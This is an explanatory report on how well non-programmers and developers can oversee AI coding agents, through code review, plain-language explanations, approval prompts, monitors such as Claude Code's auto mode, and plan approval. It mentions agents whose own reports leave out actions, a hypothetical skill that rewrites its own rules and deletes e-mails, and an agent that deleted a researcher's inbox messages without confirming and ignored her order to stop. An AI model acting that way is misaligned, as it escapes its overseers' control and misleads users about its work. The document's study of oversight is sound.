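Smart Bear saw two possible explanations for why reviewers found few defects per line in code that came with its author's notes. Authors have to go through their code again to explain it, so they may find and fix their own mistakes before anyone else looks. Or the notes may make reviewers less critical, so that they check that the code matches each note and stop asking whether it should do what the note describes. Defects found per line can't show which explanation is right, because the number would be low either way.

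To decide between the two explanations, Smart Bear read a sample of the annotated reviews. It favoured the first because reviewers often argued with the notes or raised questions about other parts of the code. The blogger who criticised the study leaned towards the second from experience, and wanted to know how often reviewers had found defects in the annotated lines. The study doesn't report that. Reviewers who argued with some notes may also have accepted others too easily, so the question remains open.

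An agent can attach notes to everything it writes. If it had to explain the receipt script, it might well notice that the script deletes e-mails. But the evidence that notes are harmless comes from reviewers who could also read the code itself, which the translator can't do.

People might also read more carefully if they know that a machine wrote the code. Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026), in *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, tested this by tracking the eyes of 32 software practitioners as they reviewed four Python files of about 77 lines each. People had written all the code, but some passages were labelled as the work of a fictional AI tool and shown with the request that had supposedly produced them. Each passage had the label for some participants and not for others, so the quality of the code couldn't explain any difference in how they read it.

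Participants spent longer looking at labelled code. The label added about five seconds to a six-line passage that normally took about 15 seconds, and about 15 seconds, a 60% increase, to a more complicated passage of 25 lines. But their eyes made no shorter jumps between points in the code. Khojah and colleagues treat shorter jumps as a sign of closer reading, so they conclude that participants took more time without being more thorough, although many said they had been. The researchers had planted faults in the files but didn't count how many of them participants found, so it's unclear whether the extra time helped.

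Fourteen participants also used the request in the label. Some treated it as background, while others moved back and forth between the request and the code to check that the tool had done what someone asked. The translator has an advantage in that she knows what she meant by her request, but she can't read the Python to check it against that request. A label wouldn't help her decide where to look either, since her agent wrote the whole skill.

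### Reading a short skill and a long one

Smart Bear's limits give a rough idea of how long a programmer would need to review an agent's code. The table compares the 140-line receipt script with a 3,000-line skill, which might also handle invoices, currencies and tax categories.

| | 140 lines | 3,000 lines |
|---|---|---|
| Sittings, at 200 lines each | 1 | 15 |
| Sittings, at 400 lines each | 1 | 8 |
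| Reading time at 500 lines an hour | 17 minutes | 6 hours |
| Reading time at 400 lines an hour | 21 minutes | 7.5 hours |
| Reading time at 300 lines an hour | 28 minutes | 10 hours |

A programmer could review the receipt script in a morning and still miss its flaws. The change with the missing check on holidays was also about 140 lines long, well within the limits, and only 21% of reviewers found the problem unprompted.

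The longer skill would take a programmer most of a working day to review at 400 lines an hour, or more than a week at one sitting a day. Few people would spend that long on a tool that files receipts, and the agent may have rewritten part of it before they finish. Someone who approves the whole skill after ten minutes has gone through it at 18,000 lines an hour, 18 times the speed at which Smart Bear assumes a reviewer isn't looking at the code.

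### Splitting the work into smaller pieces

Programmers usually split large changes into smaller ones. The agent could deliver the 3,000-line skill as 15 extensions of 200 lines, each short enough to review in one sitting. None of the studies above tested whether reviewers find more defects when a large change is split, but it's reasonable to expect some benefit for a programmer who would otherwise skim.

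Splitting a change lets reviewers pay more attention to each piece, which only helps if they can understand the code by reading it carefully. If the translator has almost no chance of seeing a defect in 3,000 lines of Python, she has almost no chance of seeing it in the 200 lines that contain it. She would make 15 uninformed decisions instead of one, and she might feel more confident afterward because each request looked small and she dealt with it properly.

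A reviewer who sees changes in small pieces can also miss their combined effect. Suppose the agent proposes an extension that saves each receipt and marks the original e-mail as "filed", and the translator approves it. A month later, the agent proposes a second extension to keep her mailbox tidy, which waits 30 days and then deletes any e-mail marked "filed". This also seems reasonable if she takes "filed" to mean mail she has dealt with herself. Together, the two extensions delete her original receipts, which is flaw B again, although neither contains a mistake that a reviewer could point to.

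The number of such combinations grows quickly, because *n* extensions form *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs. Fifteen extensions have 105 pairs, and someone who reviews the extensions one at a time never looks at any pair as a whole. When the reviewer reads the second extension, perhaps weeks after the first, she has to remember what "filed" meant in the first. Even programmers find this kind of problem demanding. Fregnan and colleagues describe an earlier experiment that linked reviewers' working memory to how well they found defects spread over several places in the code, but only weakly to how well they found other kinds.

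Splitting the work by what each piece does would help the translator more than splitting it by length. If deleting mail were a separate extension with a plain name, she could refuse it and keep the rest. She would still have to trust that the filing extension didn't delete anything, because she couldn't check that even in a shorter diff.

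## What non-programmers notice when the code is explained to them

The translator can't read her agent's script, but she can ask the agent to explain it, which is probably the most common substitute for reading code. The agent will answer within seconds in clear sentences about receipts and months, which she can judge much better than 140 lines of Python.

When a non-programmer relies on an explanation of the code, her review is only as good as the explanation and her reading of it. The explanation may be wrong, perhaps because the agent describes what it meant to write. It may be accurate but leave out the part that matters. Or it may be accurate and complete, and she still doesn't see the problem. These failures have different remedies. Checking the explanation against the code would expose a false statement, but it wouldn't help a reader who has an accurate and complete explanation and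 doesn't see what it implies.

### Business users checking an AI's analysis

Virk and Liu (2025), in *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code*, studied how well people judge an accurate explanation. They had a language model, Llama 3.1, write code to analyse 27 weeks of sales and marketing data from an imaginary television company, then describe its methods and results in plain language. Virk and Liu checked every description and edited it where necessary to make it faithful to the code and clear to a layperson.

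The participants were 10 people who worked in marketing, sales or business development and used marketing data at least once a month. None had professional experience of programming or data science, and none saw the code. For each of eight tasks, they read the request and the model's description, restated the method in their own words, and listed anything wrong or missing. A highlighted note on every task warned them that the AI often made mistakes and that some were hard to notice. The warning and the pay ($8, with a $6 bonus for the three people who did best) gave them more reason to read carefully than most users will have when they approve a skill.

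Every analysis had at least one flaw. In one, the model tried only a price of $1,000 when the task was to work out how much sales would rise with the best price between $800 and $1,200. In another, it ignored holidays when explaining sudden peaks in sales. Virk and Liu called a flaw safety-critical if overlooking it would lead directly to a poor decision, as with the untested prices.

The participants caught no flaw consistently. Half noticed the problem with the prices, but many of the other flaws were each noticed by only one person, and some of the safety-critical ones by none of the ten. A lack of technical knowledge can't fully explain why they missed so much. About 72% of the flaws they found involved data science, which none of them practised, while most missed the flaw involving holidays, which anyone in marketing knows about.

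Participants objected more often to something in the description, such as faulty logic, than to something missing from it. One task was to add new variables that might help predict sales, and nobody named a variable that the model should have added but hadn't. A likely reason is that readers can compare a statement with what they already know, but to notice a gap they have to work out, unprompted, what the analysis should have covered.

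People can overlook a stated decision too. In another task, the model searched for the best marketing plan only within the ranges the company had already tried. This excluded the obvious option of spending more on advertising than ever before, but nobody objected to the restriction.

Virk and Liu suspected that such decisions were hard to spot in the text, or that readers couldn't think of an alternative. They tested both ideas with 18 new participants and new analyses. Everyone saw half of the descriptions split into separate steps, and the other half split the same way with two alternatives listed for each step. On the pricing task, 8 of the 9 people who saw only the steps noticed that the model had tried only one price, compared with 4 of the 9 who also saw alternatives.

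Separating the steps made a substantial difference only for that one flaw, which was fairly obvious. Adding alternatives led people to find fewer flaws on three tasks, where the alternatives were technical and the flaws were simple, but many more on four others. The extra flaws had little to do with the alternatives listed. The added material may have prompted people to think harder, though Virk and Liu call this early evidence. With nine people per version, even the gap between 8 and 4 could be due to chance.

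The study can't provide a false alarm rate because every analysis in it was flawed. But some participants objected to things that were fine. One thought the model should have used more data for testing than for training, which is the reverse of normal practice.

A current model would make fewer of these mistakes than Llama 3.1, but the study measured how well the readers could judge an analysis, and better models don't change that by themselves.

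### Spreadsheet users looking for errors

Spreadsheet formulas are small programs, and ordinary users, mostly accountants, analysts and managers, have been writing and checking them for decades. *What We Don't Know About Spreadsheet Errors Today* (Panko, 2016) reports that participants in nine experiments, more than 1,000 people in total, detected 60% of errors on average. Panko puts the rate at 20% to 40% for people inspecting program code on their own.

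Part of the reason may be that a spreadsheet shows each formula's result in its cell, so a user who sees a negative salary knows something is wrong before reading the formula. But the average combines very different detection rates. In one experiment that Panko cites, experienced spreadsheet developers looked for 14 errors. Fewer than 60% caught even the simplest ones, fewer than 10% caught the three hardest, and nobody found all 14.

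In *An Empirical Study of End-User Behaviour in Spreadsheet Error Detection & Correction*, Bishop and McDaid (2008) gave a spreadsheet with 42 planted errors to 13 professionals, most of them accountants, and to 34 accounting and finance students.

| Type of error | Number planted | Corrected by professionals | Corrected by students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broken company rules | 4 | 85% | 65% |
| Faulty formulas | 26 | 79% | 63% |
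| Wrong data entries | 8 | 68% | 63% |
| Spelling and similar | 4 | 17% | 11% |
| All | 42 | 72% | 58% |

Some errors broke rules that participants had in writing, such as by paying overtime to employees who weren't entitled to it. Both groups did best on these errors, which suggests that a written statement of what should happen helps. But this wasn't always enough. One formula gave a warning when expenses exceeded 7,000, although instructions on the spreadsheet set the limit at 70,000. Nearly all the professionals checked that formula twice, but only 38% corrected it.

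The number of cells a participant inspected accounted for about 64% of the variation in how many errors they corrected. The evidence on whether experience helps is mixed. *Recommended Practices for Spreadsheet Testing* (Panko, 2007) describes a 1993 experiment in which experienced users found no more errors than inexperienced ones. Bishop and McDaid suspect this was because participants had rated their own expertise.

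People find more errors in groups than alone, but fewer than their individual detection rates would suggest. Panko (1999), in *Applying Code Inspection to Spreadsheet Testing*, had 60 students search a spreadsheet for eight planted errors, first alone and then in groups of three. Individuals found 63% of the errors and groups found 83%. Three independent reviewers who each found 63% would together have found 95%, so some errors must have been hard for nearly everyone. The groups never found an error that all three members had missed when working alone, and one group missed an error that a member had already found.

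Omissions were especially hard to notice, as in Virk and Liu's study. Panko's 2016 review reports that people rarely detect them, although they made up 31% of the errors in one spreadsheet-building experiment. If someone forgets to include a cost, the spreadsheet has no wrong number for a checker to find.

An estimate of 60% would be optimistic for the translator, because the participants could read formulas, knew they were looking for errors, and had the spreadsheet itself instead of a description. Many users will probably just check that an explanation sounds sensible. Panko's 2007 paper finds no evidence that looking over a spreadsheet in this way greatly reduces errors or catches the most serious ones.

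AI may also make spreadsheets harder to check. *Anatomy of a Spreadsheet Failure, Analysing the EuSpRIG Horror Story Corpus* (2026) warns that hidden structure becomes harder to inspect when users generate formulas they don't understand. In *TableTalk* (2025), a study of an AI spreadsheet assistant, participants did little testing, and evaluators later found errors in the formulas. One participant repeatedly told the assistant what a faulty formula should do instead of inspecting it. The translator would also have to tell her agent what her script should do instead of inspecting the code.

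### Following the agent step by step

An agent can also explain each step as it works, while the user can still intervene. *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets* (Sabouri, Saghi and colleagues, 2026) introduces Pista, an Excel agent that pauses whenever it changes data or makes a decision that affects later steps. At each pause, the user sees an explanation, the formula and the cells involved, and can ask questions or correct just that step. Sixteen people with Excel experience, most of them graduate students, did one task with Pista and another with a version that made all its changes at once and then summarised them.

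Participants understood more with Pista. When they explained what the agent had done and why, they made an average of 4.38 relevant points, compared with 2.94 with the ordinary version. It's less clear that they caught more errors. Sessions with Pista turned up an average of 2.12 issues, including some that the tool flagged, compared with 1.75 without it. Participants completed about the same share of subtasks with Pista (53%) as without it (50%). One participant trusted Pista more and so "didn't feel the need to be as thorough" in checking its work.

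Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, found a similar problem with an agent that uses a web browser. In the first of their three studies, each with 12 participants, people followed the agent's work through a log of its steps, which many found long and repetitive. One participant ordered a pizza and two side dishes, read in the log that the agent had added three items to the cart, and believed it. The cart contained only two items, which the participant could have discovered by looking at it.

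Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues compared three kinds of summary, then designed a display that spelled out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. With this display, participants found errors faster, but their final judgements were not meaningfully more accurate, and when they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right. People who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent had followed a reasonable process. *Plan-Then-Execute* (2025), a study of 248 people using agents for everyday tasks such as booking flights, likewise found that plausible plans could easily mislead users about how far to trust the agent.

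A sensible list of steps, like the receipt skill's, is good evidence that the agent understood the task but weak evidence that it carried out each step correctly.

Experts may still need the code to check an agent's work in their own field. *How Spatial Biologists Direct and Verify AI-Assisted Analyses* (2026) recorded biologists consulting the code an agent had run 31 times, and drawing on their own knowledge of the data or the field only 14 times. They couldn't tell what the agent had done, which default settings it had used, or what state the analysis was in 32 times.

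### Finishing a task without understanding the result

Users might also learn what an extension does by working with the agent while it writes the code. In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) tested how much people learn this way by asking 54 computer science students to build a web version of tic-tac-toe with a larger board. They randomly assigned some students to work with an agent that edited their files, showed the changes as diffs and summarised them. The others had a chatbot that gave only short, generic snippets, so they had to write or adapt the code themselves.

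The students with the agent finished sooner and met more of the requirements. All the students then answered questions about their own code without being able to see it, except for snippets in some questions.

| Question | Average score with agent | Average score with chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Which of these names and elements are in your code? | 70% | 79% |
| Which of these two equivalent snippets is yours? | 59% | 96% |
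| What is this piece of code for? | 63% | 86% |
| What would happen if this piece changed? | 74% | 75% |

Guessing between two snippets would score 50%, so students who had used the agent could barely recognise their own code. The last row is the most relevant to the translator, who needs to predict what her script will do but doesn't need to recognise it. The nearly equal scores there may mean that people who work with an agent still understand how the finished product behaves. Balepur and colleagues consider this possible but also suggest these questions were too easy. The students could also read the snippets in the questions, which the translator couldn't.

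All the students then had to extend their games with only the chatbot to help, and the two groups did about equally well. The students who had used the agent started from better code but understood it less, and these effects seem to have cancelled out.

The students' understanding also varied with how they used the agent. Those who at some point accepted changes file by file scored 78% on average. Those who sometimes let changes through by typing their next request averaged 62%, but they also knew less about web programming to begin with. Six students asked the agent to explain the project, and their average of 64% was the lowest for any style of prompting. Students who are lost may be more likely to ask for an explanation, so this doesn't show that explanations did harm, but asking didn't raise their scores to the level of the others.

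Students who used the agent rated their understanding of their code lower than the other group did, and in both groups these ratings tracked the actual scores. They still preferred the agent because it was quick and easy to use.

### What agents leave out of their own reports

Virk and Liu made sure their explanations were accurate and complete, but an agent normally writes its own explanations, and nobody checks them. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compared agents' final reports with logs of what the agents had done in 5,851 real coding sessions. A report mentioned about one action in eleven. A language model that saw only the report could reconstruct roughly a fifth of the log, even though it only had to name each action's type, such as reading or writing a file.

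Most of these omissions are probably harmless, since few people want to hear about every file the agent opened. The measure is also strict because it matches each claim to at most one action, so a report that the agent had updated all the tests would count as mentioning only one update. But about 0.3% of the actions were commands that are hard to reverse, such as deleting a folder and its contents, and a report that covers one action in eleven could easily omit them. Reports were no more complete in sessions that went well than in sessions that later needed human correction, so a user can't take a full report as a sign that the session went well.

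As an agent's actions departed from its original plan, its reports also tended to move closer to that plan. This makes it more plausible that an agent would describe the script it set out to write rather than the one it wrote. It is still unclear how often agents' reports are false. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich tried to measure this by having a language model judge the reports, but the model accepted 37 of 63 claims that a person reading the same log had rejected, so they drew no conclusion from its verdicts.

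Reading the skill's own instruction file may not fill the gaps. Wen (2026), in *Toward User Comprehension Supports for LLM Agent Skill Specifications*, searched the text of 878 published cybersecurity skills for wording that would help users know what to expect. 92.1% named the inputs or tools they needed, 63.0% described their output, 51.4% stated their limits, and 19.0% gave an example. Only 2.3% did all four. These figures are approximate because Wen used a program to search for typical headings and phrases and didn't check the results by hand.

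### Explaining the receipt skill

Suppose the translator asks what her receipt skill does, and the agent answers, "It saves your e-mailed receipts as PDFs, files each one under the right month and adds it to your expenses sheet. If a receipt doesn't fit the rules, it adds a rule for it and continues." The answer is clear and friendly, but it fails in a different way for each flaw.

| Flaw | How the explanation fails | A more useful sentence |
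|---|---|---|
| A: misreads foreign dates | It is wrong about the code | "A bill dated 03/04/2026 goes under March." |
| B: deletes the original e-mails | It leaves this out | "After saving a receipt, it deletes the e-mail." |
| C: writes its own rules | The sentence is complete, but she may not see what it means | "It can change its own instructions without asking you, now and in future." |

If she asks the agent about flaw A again, it may honestly repeat its mistake. Even a more accurate explanation might not be enough. If the agent told her that the script reads the month before the day, she would still have to remember that hotels in Lisbon write the day first. She knows this, but she might not connect it to the script, just as the marketers knew about holidays but missed the connection. A trial run on a real receipt would give her a concrete example that makes the connection for her.

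Flaw B would be easy to judge if the explanation mentioned it. One remedy is to make the agent answer the same yes-or-no questions about every skill, such as whether it deletes, sends or pays for anything. This replaces a possible omission with a statement that somebody can check. None of these studies tested such questions with non-programmers, and the answers could still be false, so a person or a tool would have to compare them with the code.

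*FlowCheck* (Vir, 2026) shows how a program could do part of this for web apps. The user states, in terms of the app's visible interface, what should happen to information, and a conventional analysis tool checks those statements against the code. On four apps written by Claude Code, this method found faults more accurately than three language models asked to look for bugs. A similar tool might check whether a receipt script ever deletes mail. The test did not measure whether ordinary users can write the right statements.

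With flaw C, the translator already has the full text, so a more faithful explanation would only repeat it. She needs to know what the instruction will permit months from now. Skill instructions are also written for a model, and text that works for a model can still confuse a person. In *I Would Have Written My Code Differently* (2025), a study of 32 beginners reading AI-generated code, five of them had trouble with plain-language descriptions of the problems that had worked well as prompts for the model.

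### Judging extensions from one's own agent

No published study seems to have asked non-programmers to judge extensions written by their own agents. Virk and Liu come closest, but their participants judged one-off analyses that someone else had requested, and didn't have to consider a standing authorization. Knowing what she asked for might help the translator notice more than those participants did, but having no warning, no bonus and no researcher to correct the explanation would probably make her notice less. It's hard to say which effect is larger.

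Other studies cover parts of her situation. The spreadsheet experiments included far more people, but those people could read formulas. Balepur and colleagues tested people on their own projects, but all the participants were computer science students. *From Prompting to Verification* (Fawzy, Tahir and Blincoe, 2026) surveyed 162 people who create software by prompting an AI, a third of whom were not developers. The non-developers and professionals had similar views of the code's strengths and weaknesses, but only the non-developers included people who said they never check the code before using it. About 45% of the professionals said they always check it. The survey relied on self-reports, so it doesn't show how many faults people would find if they did check.

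There is good reason to doubt that an accurate explanation makes a non-programmer a reliable reviewer, but no one has measured how often someone like the translator catches faulty code or rejects sound code. To find out, researchers would have to let people use their own agents for a while, plant faults in some of the skills, and count how many faulty and sound skills the users refuse.

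## What happens when users are asked to approve again and again

Most of the experiments so far asked people for a few decisions in one sitting. But the translator could get hundreds of requests a month, nearly all harmless, if her agent asks before every new skill, skill edit and command.

People respond less and less to a signal that keeps appearing without consequence. Psychologists call this habituation. Each time the translator approves a request and nothing goes wrong, she has a little more reason to approve the next one without reading it. Reading takes time, refusing holds up the work, and approving makes the request go away. After a few weeks, she may approve a request before she has understood it.

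A user who stops reading the requests isn't being foolish. If one request in a thousand is dangerous and each takes her 15 seconds to read, she would read for more than four hours for every dangerous request she met, and even then she might not recognise it.

### Phone users who stopped looking

Just before installing an app on early versions of Android, Google's phone system, users saw a list of the access it requested. They could accept the whole list or cancel. For *Android Permissions* (2012), Felt, Ha and colleagues surveyed 308 users online and watched another 25 choose and install apps, without telling those 25 that the study was about security.

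About 17% of people in each group looked at the permissions. Of the 24 people the researchers watched and could classify, four looked at the list, ten knew about it but didn't look, and ten didn't know it existed. Three of the ten who knew about it but didn't look volunteered that they used to look and had stopped. They may well have tired of permission warnings, which around 90% of apps showed at the time. One woman had gradually stopped worrying about apps that requested her location, because so many of them did.

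Habituation can't explain the ten people who had never noticed the list, and paying attention wouldn't have been enough. Only 8 of 302 survey respondents correctly answered all three questions about what specific permissions allowed. The permission to make phone calls appeared under the heading "Services that cost you money", and nearly as many people thought it let an app charge their credit card as knew it let the app make calls.

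Of the same 25 people, 22 did read other users' reviews before installing an app, and some had learned about permissions that way. The translator has no reviews to read for her receipt skill, because she is its only user.

### How often people approve Claude Code's requests

Until August 2026, Claude Code asked for approval by default before running commands or changing files. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (Anthropic, March 2026) reports that users accepted 93% of these prompts and warns of "approval fatigue". *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the figure was 97% by August.

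A high approval rate doesn't prove that people have stopped reading. If 99 commands in 100 are harmless, a perfect reviewer would approve 99 of them. Anthropic acknowledges that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands. The rise in the approval rate from 93% to 97% could also have come from better models or a different mix of users.

Users' settings are stronger evidence. Anthropic found that 62% of users had at some point switched the prompts off or clicked "don't ask again" for typed commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions began with the prompts off. Many users had also written rules that let the agent run any Python program, which in practice lets it do almost anything. Under such a rule, the receipt script could delete the translator's e-mails without an approval request.

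An approval prompt may not help users much. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) points out that a request to run a short Python command looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code is in the file. The paper lists user review as a contributing factor in 105 of the 290 reports it covers. In 80 reports, users had let the agent act without asking, and in 31, the prompt didn't make clear what the command would do.

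Many people seem to choose "always allow", which also approves future requests, just to stop the prompts. In *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), 13 of 16 AI agent users said they clicked it simply to dismiss prompts, and only three said they read prompts carefully. Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 more for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026). They advise against designing tools to treat repeated approvals as a stable preference, since the approvals may only reflect fatigue.

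### Anthropic's test of human approval

To find out whether people would notice a dangerous request, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company for what it described as a coding study. They worked in an environment built for the test, not on their own projects. They knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Approving it had no effect, and the research company recorded each tester's choice.

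The testers refused the dangerous command in 143 of 1,053 cases (13.6%). Auto mode, in which a separate AI model checks the agent's actions and blocks those it classifies as dangerous, stopped 937 of the same commands (89%). The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed the same.

Auto mode missed 116 commands, and the testers caught only six of those. If the testers had checked everything auto mode let through, the share of commands caught would have risen from 89.0% to 89.6%.

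Anthropic published the test to justify its upcoming change to make auto mode the default for new sessions on most of its paid plans, so it had an incentive to make manual approval look bad. The testers had none of their own files at risk and may have seen their job as finishing the task. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the fall from 17% to 5% compares different people, and Anthropic doesn't say whether it chose at random when that command appeared. It also doesn't report the testers' false alarm rate.

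The comparison is with people who click through prompts, and a careful reader might do much better. In March, Anthropic reported that auto mode had missed 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent went beyond what the user wanted, and said that auto mode was no replacement for careful human review of high-stakes systems. Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, agrees that constant approval requests don't produce safe behaviour, but points out that auto mode still let 11% of the dangerous commands through. He also wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's claims about prompt injection.

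### When dangerous requests are common

People have done much better in experiments with a higher share of bad requests. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) asked 113 people who didn't work in software to supervise an assistant through a simulated day of e-mail and travel. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond the task, such as buying an airport lounge pass or permanently deleting an old timesheet. The 34 people who had to approve or block each action blocked 60% of the ones that went beyond the task.

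In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) gave 80 volunteers 12 requests each, half of them unsafe. The 20 people who saw an ordinary approval prompt refused 45% of the unsafe requests.

| Experiment | Bad requests | Bad requests refused | Sound requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yan, approving every action | 7 of 18 | 60% | 6% |
| Hossain and colleagues, ordinary prompt | 6 of 12 | 45% | 8% |
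| Anthropic, paid testers | 1 per session | 14% | not reported |

These experiments differ in many other ways. Yan's participants read plain descriptions of everyday actions, while Anthropic's testers read computer commands. Some of Yan's bad requests were also fairly harmless, such as phoning the airport to confirm a flight without being asked, which 30 of the 34 people allowed. So we can't tell from the table how much of the difference comes from bad requests being rarer. But the difference is consistent with habituation, and it is a reason to be wary of detection rates from experiments where bad requests are common. If only one in 50 of the translator's extensions is harmful, her situation is closer to that of Anthropic's testers.

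### Careful reviewers who approve without looking

People who carefully review the code their agents write seem about as likely as others to often approve the agents' actions without close review. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) asked 203 developers how thoroughly they reviewed their agents' code and how closely they looked at proposed actions. About half said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code. Of these, 61% said they often approved at least one of seven types of action without close review, compared with 67% of the other developers, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

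One likely reason is that a developer can study a finished diff and return to it later, while a request to run a command arrives in the middle of other work and requires the developer to predict what will happen. Developers who inspected diffs were less likely to approve some of the riskier actions, including destructive commands, without scrutiny. Wu and colleagues suggest that a diff gives developers something concrete to check.

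Among developers who had heard of at least one security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who hadn't. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which matters because heavy users might both hear about more problems and approve more requests.

Among the developers, 69% also agreed that line-by-line review couldn't keep up with the amount of code agents produce. Half said they sometimes approved code they didn't fully understand because rewriting it would take too long.

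These habits are self-reported, and the sample was recruited through social media and a paid survey platform. Approving a familiar, low-risk action without looking closely may also be sensible. Still, the developers could at least check the code, which the translator can't do.

### Watching and interrupting

Experienced users seem to move away from approving each step. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that newer Claude Code users let it run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted it more often, in around 9% of turns (a turn is one stretch of work by the agent), compared with 5% for people with about ten sessions.

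Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy. New users check each action before it runs and rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something looks wrong. On this interpretation, experienced users are still supervising, and they focus their attention where it is more likely to matter.

There are other possible explanations. Experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more correction. Claude Code also asked for approval by default at the time, so some of the change may come from people finding the setting they already wanted. A higher interruption rate also doesn't show that people stop the right actions.

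People seem to interrupt agents mostly to steer the work. Claude sorted a sample of 500,000 interruptions by cause. The most common reason was to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), followed by Claude being slow, stuck or excessive (17%). Preventing damage wasn't among the common reasons Anthropic listed. Similarly, 65% of the developers in Wu and colleagues' survey said they stepped in when the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading the wrong way, and 34% said they did so when it was about to run a risky or destructive command.

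Users can probably catch misunderstandings better by interrupting the agent than by approving commands one at a time, because they can react to what it is visibly doing. This suits the translator in one respect, since she can recognise a wrong result without understanding the code. If she watched the agent sort the receipts into folders, she might notice the Lisbon hotel filed under March.

But she has to be watching and react quickly. The receipt skill may run months after she approved it, while she is on a train, and it can delete an e-mail in a fraction of a second. The agent also has to obey her. Yan describes a safety researcher who told an agent to "confirm before acting", but it began deleting messages from her real inbox without confirming and didn't stop when she told it to.

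Anthropic also warns that its findings may not carry over from programming, where people can test and compare results before releasing them. In fields where checking the work takes as much expertise as doing it, users may be slower to move from approving to monitoring, or may do it differently.

### How small risks add up

Even a reviewer who never tires will let something through if she reviews enough extensions. Suppose that 2% of the extensions an agent proposes are harmful and that the translator catches 30% of those. Both figures are invented, and 30% is generous for someone who can't read code. The chance that any given proposal is harmful and gets past her is 0.02 × 0.7, or 1.4%. If the extensions are independent of one another, the chance that she approves at least one harmful extension in 50 is

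1 − (1 − 0.02 × 0.7)^50 ≈ 51%.

Each approval is nearly always right, so her experience will keep giving her reason to think she is doing well, even as the chance that she has approved at least one harmful proposal rises above one half. The table repeats the calculation for other detection rates, still assuming that 2% of proposals are harmful.

| Share of harmful extensions she catches | After 10 proposals | After 50 | After 100 |
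|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18% | 64% | 87% |
| 30% | 13% | 51% | 76% |
| 60% | 8% | 33% | 55% |
| 90% | 2% | 10% | 18% |

If a user catches 30% of the harmful extensions instead of none, her risk of approving at least one over 50 proposals falls only from 64% to 51%. Lowering it to about 10% would require catching nine in ten, a higher rate than Aetna's inspection teams of four trained people achieved.

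The calculation also depends on her staying equally alert throughout. If she catches 30% of harmful extensions among the first 25 proposals and only 5% after that, the chance that at least one gets through rises to 56%. But some harmful extensions do little damage, and after the first bad experience she would probably read more carefully for a while.

Because a bad extension stays in use, the translator also needs to find out quickly when she has approved something she shouldn't have.

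### Fewer and larger decisions

If people stop reading approval requests because there are too many, an obvious remedy is to ask them less often, and about more important things. The usual way is to have the agent present a plan, which the user approves once before the agent carries out all the steps.

Anthropic reports that Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents but only 3% of individual permission requests. This is encouraging because it suggests that people who click through commands will still object to something they have read.

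Rejecting plans more often than commands doesn't show that users judge plans well. A plan contains many choices, and a user can reject it just to change one of them, so many rejections may be requests for a revision. Most commands are harmless, so a low rejection rate for them is reasonable. Frequent rejections help only if users reject bad plans more often than good ones. To compare how well users judge plans and commands, researchers would have to plant faults in both.

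People may be better at reviewing plans, because a plan is written in ordinary language and concerns what the user wants, which she knows better than anyone. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) studied about 400,000 Claude Code sessions and found that people typically made most of the decisions about what to do, while Claude made most of those about how to do it. Asking people to approve plans matches that division.

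The plan's format may also help. *Waypoint* (2026) describes a tool that marks the decisions in a coding agent's plan and lets users comment on or reject individual parts. With the tool, the 16 participants felt better able to judge the plan's assumptions and were more willing to let the agent carry out the plan by itself. But these results are the participants' own ratings, and greater willingness is an improvement only if the plan is good.

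Grouping approval requests into batches barely reduces the risk unless the user spends the time it saves on reviewing more carefully. Suppose the agent presents the 50 extensions in five batches of ten, and the translator still catches 30% of the batches that contain something harmful. The chance that at least one harmful batch gets through is about 50%, almost the same as before. If having fewer requests helps her concentrate and she catches 60% of the harmful batches, the chance falls to 32%.

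Batches also give users more to lose by refusing. If one extension in a batch of ten is harmful, a user who refuses the batch loses up to nine useful ones. Android users had the same problem, since they could only accept all of an app's permissions or do without the app. An agent can avoid this by letting the user reject individual extensions, but then she has to make ten decisions again.

Another way to reduce requests is to let users set rules in advance. Yan tested this with 35 of the participants, who chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information. This cut the average number of prompts from 18 to about 11, but these participants blocked 40% of the actions that went beyond the task, compared with 60% among people who decided on each action individually.

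They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which put off the decision until the agent was about to act. When it asked, they usually agreed. Of the 29 people it asked about permanently deleting the old timesheet, 17 allowed it, compared with 12 of the 34 who had no rules. The agent asked 56 times about an action the person had earlier said it should never take, and the person approved 24 of those requests. Yan can't say why the approval rate was higher, partly because people who chose "never" dropped out of the comparison. But fewer prompts didn't make these people stricter, and they felt as much in control as everyone else.

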